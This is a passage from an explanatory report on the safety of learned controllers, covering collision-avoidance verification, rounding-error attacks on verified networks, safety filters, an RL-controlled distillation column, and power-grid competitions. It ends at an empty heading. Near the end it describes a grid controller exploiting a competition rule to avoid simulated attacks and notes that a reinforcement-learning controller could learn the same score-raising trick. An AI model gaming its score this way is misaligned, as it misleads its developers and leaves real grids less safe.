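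Random testing would probably have missed most of these cases. When Bak and Tran simulated 1.5 million encounters at the same height, they found 17 near collisions on average. When the heights were converging, the average was 0.07, so about 93 per cent of such test runs would have found none. In every near collision that random testing found at the same height, the other aircraft was flying at more than 927 feet a second, or about 1,020 kilometres an hour, faster than airliners usually cruise. Searching backwards also found a collision with an aircraft flying at 390 feet a second, an ordinary speed for a propeller-driven airliner.

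The system was proved safe under narrower conditions, with the drone itself flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, a speed few drones reach. The proof took 32 minutes and covered 3.7 million cases, but it applies only to the version with rounded inputs.

The search looked for the worst encounters, not the most common ones, so these results do not give the probability of a collision in real traffic. They also do not show whether the original table would have avoided the same collisions, so the compression may not have caused them. But the tail-chase case shows how a system with a lower average collision rate can still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. Nobody is on board the drone, but if the other aircraft were an airliner, one such collision could kill more people than the accident at Überlingen.

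Closed-loop proofs remain limited to small networks and short periods. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a yearly comparison of verification tools on 12 test problems. One is a collision-avoidance system that uses climbs and descents and consists of nine networks with 100 hidden units each. Another is adaptive cruise control with a network of five layers of 20 units. For the cruise control problem, the tools have to show that the car keeps its distance for five seconds after the car ahead starts to slow down, when the starting speeds are known to within 0.2 metres a second.

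### Rounding errors

Proofs like the one above use exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, which keeps about seven significant digits, adding 1 to 100 million leaves it unchanged. Subtracting 100 million then gives 0 instead of 1, while subtracting before adding the 1 gives the right answer. Two programs that add up the same network's weights in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs.

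Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that these differences can make a verified property fail. They tested two small image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for colour photographs. The property was robustness, meaning that no change to a picture within a set limit per pixel can alter its label. They adjusted the brightness of each picture until a verification program only just judged it robust. Then they took the altered picture within the limit that came closest to getting a different label, and randomly changed its pixels by less than a millionth of their range until the classifier gave a different label when run.

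This worked in 82 of 320 cases. The success rate depended on the software that ran the network. With identical networks on the same graphics processor, it worked in 32 of 64 cases using one fast method and in 8 of 64 using a different method.

Such failures would rarely happen by accident, because Jia and Rinard searched for pictures on the edge of what the program could prove. In the drone example, the proven margin of 1 is far larger than any rounding error in so small a calculation, but a margin of 0.0000001 would not be. Requiring a larger margin therefore helps, but Jia and Rinard warn that it guarantees nothing unless someone has calculated how large the errors can be in both the verification program and the software that runs the network. Reluplex had the same weakness. Katz and colleagues monitored its rounding errors and kept them small, but said this did not guarantee correct results.

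Researchers still have no complete solution to the problem of rounding differences. For the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues changed the rules for counterexamples that violate a property only because of a small rounding difference. A tool that reports one still earns points, but the organisers no longer treat it as proof that another tool was wrong. They acknowledge that the verdict on the closest cases can still depend on the computer that runs the network.

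### Repairing a controller with a verifier

When a proof fails, engineers have to change the controller. Blocking the last command before an accident is often too late. A car moving at 20 metres a second that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If a stationary vehicle is 30 metres ahead, no command will prevent a collision, so the repair has to change what the car does while the gap is still more than 40 metres.

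Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) automated this search in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*. Their method works on controllers that divide all possible situations into cells and give one command for each cell. It calculates which situations the machine can reach. If any are unsafe, it works backwards one step at a time until it finds other commands that would avoid the danger. It then changes the commands in only the relevant cells. A safety filter, by contrast, overrides commands while the machine is running.

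The researchers tested the method on five cruise controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Given only the requirement that the car must not hit the one ahead, the method repaired all five in an average of 19 seconds and proved that the repaired controllers would never cause a collision with a car ahead driving at constant speed. When the researchers also supplied the set of situations from which a collision is unavoidable, the repairs altered about 8 per cent of the controllers' behaviour. Two retraining methods altered 48 and 97 per cent, which created more opportunities for new faults.

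In another test, a simulated car completed 1,000 sampled trips without any unsafe behaviour, but the proof failed at the third step. The method repaired the controller in 42 seconds by changing 39 cells. Kresse and colleagues note that the sampled trips may have missed a rare failure, or the controller may have been safe all along. Their calculation of reachable situations is conservative and can include some that never occur.

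All of this work used simple simulated tasks, and the guarantees hold only if the equations describe the real vehicle correctly. The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. With ten divisions per input, five inputs give 100,000 cells and ten give 10 billion. Kresse and colleagues consider larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

### Why cameras are harder

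The ACAS Xu networks suit formal verification because each input has a physical meaning. An engineer can describe "another aircraft directly ahead and approaching" by giving a range for each of five numbers. A colour picture with a million pixels has three million numbers, and nearly every combination of them looks like static. A tiny fraction of the combinations show an aircraft ahead, and these include different aircraft at different distances, in front of cloud, sea or a low sun. Nobody can write down which combinations these are, so an engineer cannot state the property that a network with pictures as input should have.

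Researchers usually prove something narrower, the kind of robustness that Jia and Rinard tested. They show that the label of one real picture stays the same if no pixel changes by more than a small amount. In Jia and Rinard's experiment with colour photographs, the limit was 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, and the proof succeeded for only about 45 per cent of the test pictures. *Science of Safe AI* says that such limits have little to do with real changes in camera images, such as those caused by rain and fog. Fog can change every pixel by far more than 2 steps, and a proof for one photograph does not cover others.

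Engineers can try to avoid the problem by verifying only the controller and assuming a maximum error for the camera system, such as 50 metres in the position of another aircraft. The closed-loop proof can then allow for every error up to that size. But, as with Miao and colleagues' correction for cruise control, the maximum error has to come from examples, and assuming one does not help if the camera system misses the other aircraft.

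## A learned controller on a chemical distillation column

Since 2022, a controller trained by reinforcement learning has operated two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column belongs to ENEOS Materials, a maker of synthetic rubber, and the controller comes from Yokogawa, an automation company. In their public accounts, the companies mention no formal verification like that done on the collision-avoidance networks. To prevent accidents, they rely on limits on the controller's commands and on the plant's existing alarms and shutdown systems.

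### The column and its two valves

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber and a flammable gas at room temperature. Heat at the bottom of the column boils part of the liquid. Substances that boil easily rise as vapour, while the rest collect below as liquid. Butadiene and the hydrocarbons mixed with it have similar boiling points, so conditions in the column have to stay steady. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that a fluctuating liquid level can spoil the product.

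ENEOS heats the column with waste heat and steam, and wants to use as little steam as possible. The plant's conventional control software could not do this while keeping the liquid level steady, partly because the weather kept changing the temperature. Operators therefore adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

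The learned controller now makes these adjustments, keeping the level within 5 per cent of a target while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa developed the algorithm, called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, says that designing the reward is the key to reinforcement learning. A limit that the designers left out of the reward would not influence the training, just as the turbines' rough range did not influence the load controller at Sayano-Shushenskaya.

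### From the simulator to the plant

The project began in August 2020, when the plant still belonged to JSR Corporation. Engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it, so the controller's early mistakes did no harm. They then checked its actions against their own knowledge of the process. If they could not explain its behaviour, or saw no clear energy saving, they trained it further.

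For the next six months the controller only gave advice. Operators reviewed its recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the plant's control system. This tested the controller on real measurements but could not show what the rejected recommendations would have done.

On 17 January 2022 the controller began to move the valves itself. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told a Yokogawa conference in 2026 that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Fixed rules limited the controller's commands. The plant's alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that stop equipment when a measurement passes a limit) stayed on. Operators could switch the controller off and return to the old system.

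The first test lasted 35 days. Control Global reports that nobody took over manually, but operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the controller. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who cannot tell an unusual but good command from a mistake may stop the controller needlessly or learn to leave it alone even when it is wrong.

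### What the results support

ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023, after almost a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it kept the column stable while the outside temperature varied by about 40°C, and used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. According to a footnote, that percentage refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the saving does not apply to the whole plant. According to Sakura, by 2026 the controller had run for more than four years without problems caused by the model.

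All these figures come from the vendor and its customer. Automation World's *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls JSR Chemical Plant* (2022) repeated the companies' claims about the first test, and Yokogawa sponsored Control Global's article. None of these accounts includes an independent measurement. The companies acknowledged in 2022 that there were "still many situations where veteran operators must step in".

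Yokogawa's two accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the controller changed after a plant shutdown. The 2023 announcement cites as a strength that the same model could remain in use after the company modified the plant during a routine shutdown. But the later customer story describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown. Both could be true if they refer to different shutdowns, but if they refer to the same one, the test provides little evidence of how well an unchanged controller copes with a changed plant.

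One ENEOS employee told Yokogawa that the controller's reliability was 100 per cent. By the rule used earlier for Waymo's mileage, four years of continuous running without a failure is still compatible with one failure every 16 months. The plant would have to run for about 30 years without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in ten years. The record is good evidence that the controller works in ordinary conditions, but the plant has to rely on its other safeguards for protection against a rare failure.

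### Texas City: an overfilled column

On 23 March 2005, a distillation column at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overflowed during a restart, causing an explosion that killed 15 people and injured 180. The column had conventional controls with no learned software. *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board's report, describes how the crew filled the 52-metre tower almost to the top while their instruments showed less than three metres of liquid.

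The crew pumped liquid into the tower for more than three hours with the outlet valve closed. The written procedure required the valve to be open, but the operator at the control panel believed he had instructions to keep it shut. The level transmitter covered only the bottom 2.7 metres of the tower, and its reading fell as the real level rose:

| Time | Level on the display (metres) | Real level (metres) |
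|---|---|---|
| 11:16 | 2.6 | 20 |
| 11:50 | 2.6 | 30 |
| 12:42 | 2.4 | 43 |
| 13:04 | 2.4 | 48 |

The transmitter used a displacer, a solid body that hangs in the liquid and seems lighter the deeper it is submerged. Once the liquid covers the displacer, adding more does not change the reading. But heating the liquid makes it less dense, so the displacer seems heavier and the reading falls. CSB found that the transmitter was not calibrated for the liquid's density at its operating temperature, so it showed its range as partly filled when it was full. The operator expected the level to fall as the tower warmed up, and he trusted the reading.

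He had few other ways to tell how full the tower was. One alarm used the same transmitter. It had sounded during the night and stayed on, but crews routinely filled the tower past the level that triggered it. A second alarm had its own switch, which worn, misaligned parts had jammed. A glass gauge on the tower had been too dirty to read for years. The control system showed the flows into and out of the unit on separate screens, so the imbalance between them was easy to miss.

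The tower had no device to shut off the pumps automatically when the liquid level got too high, and CSB notes that even if the instruments had worked, the operators would have had to respond themselves. At 13:14 liquid spilled into the pipe at the top of the tower. Its weight raised the pressure below and opened three relief valves, which released almost 200,000 litres in six minutes. The liquid flowed into a drum with a chimney open to the air and shot out like a geyser. An idling truck probably ignited the vapour. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, some only 37 metres from the drum.

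BP had received warnings that a tower could overfill. In 1994 another tower in the same unit had overfilled while a faulty transmitter misled the crew. After a similar accident at Milford Haven in Wales that year, the British safety regulator recommended automatic devices to prevent overfilling. But a safety review at Texas City concluded that overfilling the tower was not credible, because the transmitter and its alarm would prevent it. BP then left both off its list of critical instruments, and technicians maintained them poorly.

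Chemical accidents can be far larger. In 1984, a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the surrounding city.

### Why layers have to be independent

Engineers estimate how well a series of safeguards works by multiplying. Suppose that the controller of a column fails once in ten years in a way that would overfill it. Two level switches, each with its own valve on the feed pipe, can stop the flow. Each fails once in 100 demands. If all the failures are independent, the accident rate is

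0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year, or one accident in 100,000 years.

Neither switch is very reliable on its own, but together they reduce the risk 10,000-fold. Accidents would be rare even if the learned controller failed fairly often. Its four years without failure are consistent with an average of one failure every 16 months, and at that rate two independent switches would still limit accidents to about one every 13,000 years.

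Now suppose that an engineer saves money by connecting both valves to the controller's own level sensor. One in five of the controller's failures occurs because this sensor reads too low. In those cases a valve connected to the sensor stays open, because the measured level never reaches its limit:

| Arrangement | Accidents per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Both valves have their own sensors | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 | 100,000 years |
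| One valve shares the controller's sensor | 0.02 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0002 | 4,800 years |
| Both valves share the controller's sensor | 0.02 + 0.08 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.02 | 50 years |

Sharing one sensor makes accidents 2,000 times more frequent, even though the plant still has two extra valves. Making the valves more reliable would hardly help, because nearly all the risk comes from the sensor.

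Safeguards with separate sensors can still fail together if they depend on the same maintenance programme. At Texas City, a weak programme was responsible for both the jammed alarm and the dirty gauge. Technicians told the CSB that they had no written procedures for testing and maintaining the unit's instruments.

The CSB cites a ranking in which passive safeguards, such as keeping less flammable material on site, are the most reliable. Active ones, such as emergency shutdown systems, come next, and procedures that people have to follow come last. At Yokkaichi, the interlocks are active safeguards and the operators' power to stop the controller is a procedural one. The calculation shows that whether interlocks have their own sensors can matter more than the quality of the learned controller, but the published accounts do not specify whether Yokkaichi's do.

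The operators may also become a weaker safeguard over time. Yokogawa lists a lighter workload among the benefits of its controller, but operators who no longer adjust the valves every 15 minutes will get out of practice. Managers might also employ fewer of them. CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that one of the agency's 26 recommendations is still open. In it, the agency asks the US workplace regulator to require a safety review before companies make staffing or budget cuts that may affect process safety.

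### Checking each command

An interlock usually acts only when a measurement reaches a fixed limit. Run-time safety filters, which check each command before it reaches the valve, can intervene earlier. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds. Each has to intervene while there is still a command that can keep the system safe.

Suppose the level in a tank is rising by q percentage points a minute, and the inlet valve closes so slowly that it can lower q by at most 1 each minute. Even if the valve starts to close immediately, the level will rise by another q²/2 points before it stops. At q = 6, that is 18 points, so a tank at 80 per cent will peak at 98, but one at 90 per cent will overflow even though the valve is working.

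The filter therefore needs a measure of how much room is left after the fastest possible stop:

b = 100 − L − q²/2

The tank is recoverable as long as b is zero or more. Closing the valve at full speed then keeps the tank recoverable until the level stops rising.

The simplest filter is a switch. Before passing on a command, it calculates the state the command would produce and simulates a backup controller starting from that state. Here the backup just closes the valve. If the backup could still prevent an overflow, the filter passes the command on. Otherwise the backup takes over. Nobody needs to understand the learned controller, because only the backup has to be trustworthy. Engineers call this arrangement a Simplex architecture.

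A barrier condition limits each command more gradually. It restricts how much of the margin b a single command may use up. Schoellig and colleagues write it as

b(next state) − b(current state) ≥ −α(b(current state)),

where the function α sets the limit. With α(b) = 0.2b, each command may use at most a fifth of the remaining margin. Suppose the level is 70 per cent and q is 4, so b = 100 − 70 − 8 = 22. After a minute the margin must be at least 17.6:

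| Change in q over the next minute | Level after a minute | New q | New margin | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 74.5 | 5 | 13 | No |
| 0 | 74 | 4 | 18 | Yes |
| −1 | 73.5 | 3 | 22 | Yes |

If the learned controller proposes +1, the filter replaces it with the closest allowed command, about +0.09. The switch would have let +1 through, because the backup could still have stopped the level at 87. The switch intervenes later than the filter, but much more abruptly.

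Finding the recoverable states is harder for a real column, which has many more variables than a level and a rate. Working backwards from the dangerous states on a grid, much as Bak and Tran did for colliding aircraft, can find almost the whole recoverable set, but only for systems with few variables. A barrier function such as b takes less computation to use, but it usually covers only part of the set and is difficult to construct for complicated systems. A predictive filter searches for a short plan that begins with the proposed command and ends in a small region known to be safe. If it finds none, it makes the smallest change to the command that allows one. This avoids calculating the set in advance, but the computer must do the search while the column is running and may have only a fraction of a second.

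The fixed rules at Yokkaichi may be simpler than any of these methods. A limit on how far a valve can open, for example, slows the filling of a tank but cannot prevent an overflow if the valve stays open long enough. To prevent an overflow, a rule has to take the tank's level into account.

### How a filter fails

A filter calculates the margin from measurements, so a wrong measurement can make it approve a fatal command. Suppose the tank in the example is at 95 per cent but the sensor shows 70. With q = 4, the filter calculates a margin of 22, while the true margin is 100 − 95 − 8 = −3. The tank will overflow whatever anyone does to the valve, but the filter lets filling continue. At Texas City, a filter that used the transmitter would have calculated a growing margin for three hours. Subtracting an allowance for sensor error helps only if the error stays within that allowance, and no sensible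 allowance would have covered an error of 45 metres.

The plant can also change. If dirt makes the valve close at half its normal speed, the level rises by q² before it stops, instead of q²/2. At a level of 80 per cent and q = 6, the filter predicts a peak of 98 per cent, but the level would rise to 116 per cent, so the tank overflows. The measurements are all correct, but the filter's calculation still uses the valve's normal closing speed.

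Finally, the filter may have no safe command left, either because a disturbance is larger than the designers assumed or because two safety rules conflict. Suppose an engineer adds a rule that q may fall by no more than 0.5 a minute, because closing the valve faster would cause a dangerous pressure surge in the pipe. At a level of 80 per cent and q = 6, no command satisfies both the new rule and the barrier condition. The designers should have recalculated the recoverable states for the slower closing speed, which would have allowed q = 6 only at levels up to 64 per cent.

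A filter also needs instructions for when no command meets every limit. Repeating the last command would be a poor choice if that command was filling the tank. Schoellig and colleagues describe the option of allowing a limit to be broken at a high penalty, which keeps the program running but gives up the guarantee that the limit will hold. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), which deals with Simplex switches, notes that barrier filters can also fail because the calculation takes too long. For some systems, that time is difficult to bound.

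A filter can prevent accidents and still harm the plant. Near the edge of the safe set, small fluctuations can switch the rule on and off rapidly and wear out the valve. According to *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), a filter can also stop a system from settling where its original controller would have brought it. A tank might then stay just below its limit instead of returning to its target, leaving little margin for the next disturbance.

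### Keeping a filter valid as the plant changes

In *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency*, Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a filter's assumptions become outdated. They trained controllers to steer a simulated vehicle past ten round obstacles to a goal. The filter kept the vehicle's distance from each obstacle greater than its braking distance, mv²/(2F), where m is the vehicle's mass, v its speed towards the obstacle and F its maximum braking force. Halving the maximum braking force doubles the braking distance.

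The researchers then changed the braking force and the mass, and ran five trained controllers 100 times each at every setting. With the old filter, the vehicles collided mainly when the brakes were weak or the mass was high. After the researchers gave the filter the new values, there were no collisions at any setting. With weak brakes, the updated filter intervened more often. Retraining the controllers as well made little difference in many cases, so most of the safety came from the filter.

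The experiment is encouraging for planned changes, such as a new pump, because an engineer can enter the new values before restarting the plant. It does not solve the problem of the dirty valve, because a plant's staff may not know that anything has changed. Stolz and colleagues took the new values directly from the simulator.

Designers can prepare for unknown changes by assuming the worst within a fixed range. This makes the filter cautious all the time, and it still fails if the change is outside the range. Some adaptive filters narrow the range as measurements accumulate. *LBA-CBF* (2026) warns that the standard version does not widen the range again if the system later changes. If months of measurements had shown that a valve closes quickly, the filter would still assume a fast valve after dirt had slowed it.

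*LBA-CBF* instead proposes keeping a set of possible models, such as one for a fast valve and one for a slow valve. At every step, the filter compares how well each model would have predicted a fixed number of recent measurements. Older measurements drop out, so they cannot outweigh the new ones for long. But the set has to contain a model close to the truth, and the filter may rely on the wrong one until it has enough new measurements.

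*Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) describes a filter that enforces the barrier condition on a known mathematical model instead of directly on the real plant, whose behaviour is uncertain. The filter keeps the model within safe limits, and an adaptive controller makes the plant follow the model. The filter also leaves a margin for the difference between the two. The guarantee depends on that difference staying within limits, so a sudden fault outside the assumptions could still cause an accident.

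All methods that learn from recent behaviour have trouble with equipment that rarely moves. A feed valve that has stayed half open for a month provides no data on how fast it can close, so the filter may not detect a fault until an emergency. Operators can reduce this risk by regularly moving the valve slightly and measuring its response. They can also install a separate shut-off valve with its own level switch, which needs no model of the plant, though that valve also needs testing.

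## Learned control of power grids

A program that ran a national electricity grid would affect the heating, water supply and hospitals of millions of people, whereas the controller at Yokkaichi moves two valves on one column. Researchers have trained such grid programs in simulation since 2019. In their public plans, grid operators give learned software a smaller role, mostly advising the people who do the switching.

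### How a grid collapses

A grid stores very little electricity, so power stations must produce as much as customers use at every moment. Automatic generation control, the kind of software that adjusted the turbines at Sayano-Shushenskaya, corrects small mismatches. If a shortage is too large for it to correct, operators have to disconnect some customers, which engineers call load shedding. Otherwise the grid's frequency keeps falling, power stations shut down to avoid damage, and the shortage grows.

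Transmission lines can also fail one after another. Power spreads over the available lines according to their electrical properties, and a line that carries too much heats up and sags. A protective switch disconnects, or "trips", the line before the heat damages it. The power it carried then moves immediately to the remaining lines.

Suppose three identical parallel lines each carry 60 MW to a city, and each trips above 80 MW. Lightning disconnects one of them:

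| Lines in service | Power on each line (MW) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | Stable |
| 2 | 90 | Both overloaded, and one trips |
| 1 | 180 | The last line trips |
| 0 | – | Blackout |

To prevent a citywide blackout, operators would have to cut the city's demand by 20 MW before the second line trips. They normally avoid having to act this quickly by following the N-1 rule, which requires that the loss of any one line or power station leave everything else within its limits. Here the rule allows the lines to carry at most 160 MW in total, or about 53 MW each.

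Operators can also relieve a congested line by changing the connections inside a substation, which sends some of the power along other routes. This costs almost nothing, whereas paying one power station to produce less and another to produce more is expensive. But a large grid has too many combinations of switch settings for anyone to check them all, so researchers hope machine learning can find good ones.

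### Texas, February 2021

In February 2021, severe cold disabled power stations across Texas. For more than two days, an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service, nearly half the grid's record winter demand (*The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas*, a 2021 report by FERC, the US energy regulator). The grid operator ordered load shedding to prevent a complete collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for up to four days (*Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*, American City & County). No learned controller caused the crisis, and people gave the orders to disconnect customers.

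Texas DSHS (2021), the state health department, confirmed 246 deaths from the storm. Insurance Journal (2022) gives the causes:

| Cause | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Hypothermia | 161 |
| Worsening of an existing illness, for example after interrupted dialysis or oxygen treatment | 25 |
| Dangerous roads | 22 |
| Carbon monoxide poisoning | 19 |
| Fire | 10 |
| Falls and other injuries | 9 |

Of the people who died of hypothermia, 125 were 60 or older. Some of the 246 people would have died even if the power had stayed on, most obviously those killed on icy roads. But the count is probably too low overall, because it includes only deaths that a medical certifier linked to the storm. If someone had a heart attack in an unheated flat, the certifier might not mention the cold on the death certificate.

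Estimates of excess deaths, the number above what is normal for the time of year, avoid this problem. The Texas Tribune (2022) cites a BuzzFeed report that the true toll was probably four or five times the state's count, then 151, or about 600 to 750 deaths. This method also counts deaths that the cold would have caused without a blackout, so neither figure isolates the effect of losing power.

A blackout caused by a learned controller's mistake could kill people in the same ways. The toll would depend heavily on the weather and how quickly operators restored power. An hour without electricity on a mild day would be dangerous mainly for people who rely on medical equipment.

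### The silent alarms of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. Hand-written software contributed to this blackout without sending a single wrong command to the grid. FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio, relied on an alarm program to tell its operators when a line tripped or approached its limit. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs the afternoon:

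| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls while processing an alarm, and new data pile up behind it |
| 14:41 | The main server fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup server |
| 14:54 | The backup server fails |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and trips at 44% of its rated load |
| 15:08 | Computer staff restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and trips at 88% |
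| 15:41 | A third does the same at 93% |
| 15:42 | The control room tells the computer staff that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | Another major line trips, and the failures spread across the region |

After the first line tripped, FirstEnergy's grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but its operators did not know. They took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. When a neighbouring utility phoned at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped, FirstEnergy had no record of the event, and the operator dismissed the report. The backup server also failed because it received the same stalled program, a common-cause failure.

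The regional coordinator, MISO, had a separate tool that might have let it warn FirstEnergy. The tool, a state estimator, combines measurements with a map of the grid to calculate the flow on every line, and a second program then tests what would happen if any line failed. At about 12:15 the estimator's results disagreed with the measurements, because its map showed a disconnected line as in service. An analyst corrected the map but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on before going to lunch. Another wrong line status then delayed the repair. The tool was effectively out of service until 16:04, two minutes before the failures began to spread.

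The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004) says the alarm fault was buried in software compiled from four million lines of code. However, *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by NERC, the industry's reliability body, objects to explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". It blames people and organisations instead, for example for letting trees grow into the lines. The two accounts are compatible, because trimmed trees would have kept the three lines in service, and working alarms would have given the operators up to an hour to respond to the first failure.

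### A competition to run a simulated grid

In 2019, RTE, the French transmission operator, started a series of competitions called Learning to Run a Power Network. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that a program cannot learn by trial and error on a real grid, so the competitors trained their programs, called agents, in a simulator.

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 edition of this contest. Every five minutes of a simulated week, an agent received the flow on each line, the production and consumption at each substation, and the state of every connection. It could choose among more than 70,000 switching actions and change the output of power stations. It could test an action in the simulator first, but could not foresee later demand or line failures. The simulation ended if any customers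 lost power.

An agent scored −100 for an immediate blackout, 0 for lasting as long as a program that did nothing, and 80 for completing a week. It could earn up to 20 more points by reducing costs, but no agent earned any. The final score was the average over 24 weeks. In one track, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times. The other track tested agents on unfamiliar mixes of renewable and conventional power.

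A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with 59.26 points against the opponent and 51.06 on the unfamiliar mixes. The team first cut the list of actions to 1,000. It then trained a neural network to choose among them, partly by varying the network's numbers at random and keeping the versions that survived longest. Like the other leading learned agents, it combined the network with simulation:

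1. If no line is close to its limit, leave the grid alone.
2. Otherwise, let the network propose the most promising actions.
3. Simulate the effect of each proposal.
4. Carry out the one with the best result.

The simulation worked like a safety filter, and it also accounted for much of the controllers' performance. The runner-up on the unfamiliar mixes used no learning. It simulated actions from a list of 200 and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. Learning seems to have helped more against the opponent, where a similar program came fifth with 41.38.

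The leading agents still often failed to keep the grid running. In 9 of the 24 weeks with the opponent and 7 of the 24 with unfamiliar mixes, none of them completed the week. Marot and colleagues think that about five of these 16 weeks were impossible or nearly impossible to complete with the actions allowed.

On one simulated December morning, after the opponent disconnected a very important line, Baidu's agent kept the grid running with 20 actions in four hours, some in sequences of three to five that human operators would find hard to work out. No other agent survived this attack. Baidu's agent then failed to keep the grid running after another attack that, according to Marot and colleagues, a person could probably have handled. They call some of its moves "super-human", judging by the difficulty of the sequences rather than a contest with operators.

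### Unfamiliar conditions

The agents in the second track had trained on grids with 10 to 30 per cent renewable power. Each test week with 17 or 22 per cent was completed by at least one agent, and the seven weeks that no agent completed all had 27 or 32 per cent. Only 32 per cent is outside the training range, so distribution shift cannot fully explain the failures. A higher share of renewables also makes a grid harder to run, and three of the seven weeks began with overloads that probably no agent could have corrected.

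An earlier Baidu agent, trained without attacks, scored 58 on a competition without them and 19 on one with them. The 2020 winner, trained with attacks, scored 71 and 61. The agents differed in other ways too, but the earlier one lost 39 points under attack and the winner lost 10, which suggests that training against attacks made a large difference.

### Results up to 2026

Learned controllers now do much better on a small grid. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) used a learned agent that searches through possible sequences of actions, the approach behind the winner of the 2022 competition. On a grid with 14 substations, it survived 98.43 per cent of a 28-day simulation on average, compared with 10.5 per cent for a program that did nothing. The agent's figure averages the best result from each of four training runs, so typical performance would be somewhat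 lower. Zetto and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning needs to be combined with rules based on knowledge of the grid.

Larger grids remain difficult. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) calls an agent adapted from the 2023 winner a "highly specialized engineering solution", tailored to the actions available on one grid. Such an agent may need a lot of work before it can run another grid.

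*A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that ranked among the top five in the 2026 competition, which used a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. The controller completed 189 of the 208 weeks in the final test and made 99 per cent of its decisions in less than 0.77 seconds. But it used conventional optimisation and simulation to choose actions, rather than a learned rule.

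Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried adding learning in three places. A network that proposed extra actions made no measurable difference, and one that ranked the actions did only as well as the hand-written formula. A network that chose actions directly performed worse after training than before. They stress that these results apply to the models they tested, not to learned control in general.

Their controller also took advantage of a rule of the competition. The simulated opponent cancelled its attack on a region if one of the lines it could target there was already out of service, so the controller kept one such line disconnected in each of the three regions whenever it could. In 764 practice weeks, the opponent carried out 62 attacks, compared with 2,378 without this tactic. The controller completed 706 of those weeks with the tactic, up from 679 without it.

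This would be a bad idea on a real grid, because a storm can still hit a region that already has a line out of service, and the region would have one line fewer when it arrived. People designed this trick deliberately and described it openly. A controller trained by reinforcement learning could learn the same trick because it improves the score, and its developers might mistake the improvement for skill at handling attacks.

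Losing 19 weeks out of 208 amounts to about one blackout every 11 weeks. The competition deliberately includes frequent line failures, so this rate isn't a forecast for a real grid. Even a perfect result would have been weak evidence of safety. By the rule used for Waymo's mileage, 208 weeks without a blackout would show with 95 per cent confidence only that blackouts happened less than about once every 69 weeks.

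### What operators use

Forecasting is the most established use of learned software in the power industry. Operators need to predict demand, wind and sunshine, and they have long records to train models on. People use the forecasts to make decisions, but the forecasting software does not control equipment.

Tools that recommend switching actions are less advanced. Slides from a 2023 session at TU Delft, with speakers from the Belgian operator Elia and the Dutch operator TenneT, describe the aim as an AI assistant that recommends actions to human operators. Marot and colleagues, who include staff of RTE and TenneT, also favour an assistant over a fully autonomous system. *White paper L2RPN 2023* (2024), by Artelys, a software company that took part in the competitions, describes a tool the company was developing for TenneT that would give operators a plan of substation connections for the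 following day.

Adoption has been slow. According to a project description on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, AI tools remain underused because planners and operators are reluctant to adopt methods they cannot fully understand or trust. A brief search found no operator that lets a learned program switch a transmission grid without human approval. The search did not cover internal procedures or local distribution networks, so there may be exceptions.

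### Harm without direct control

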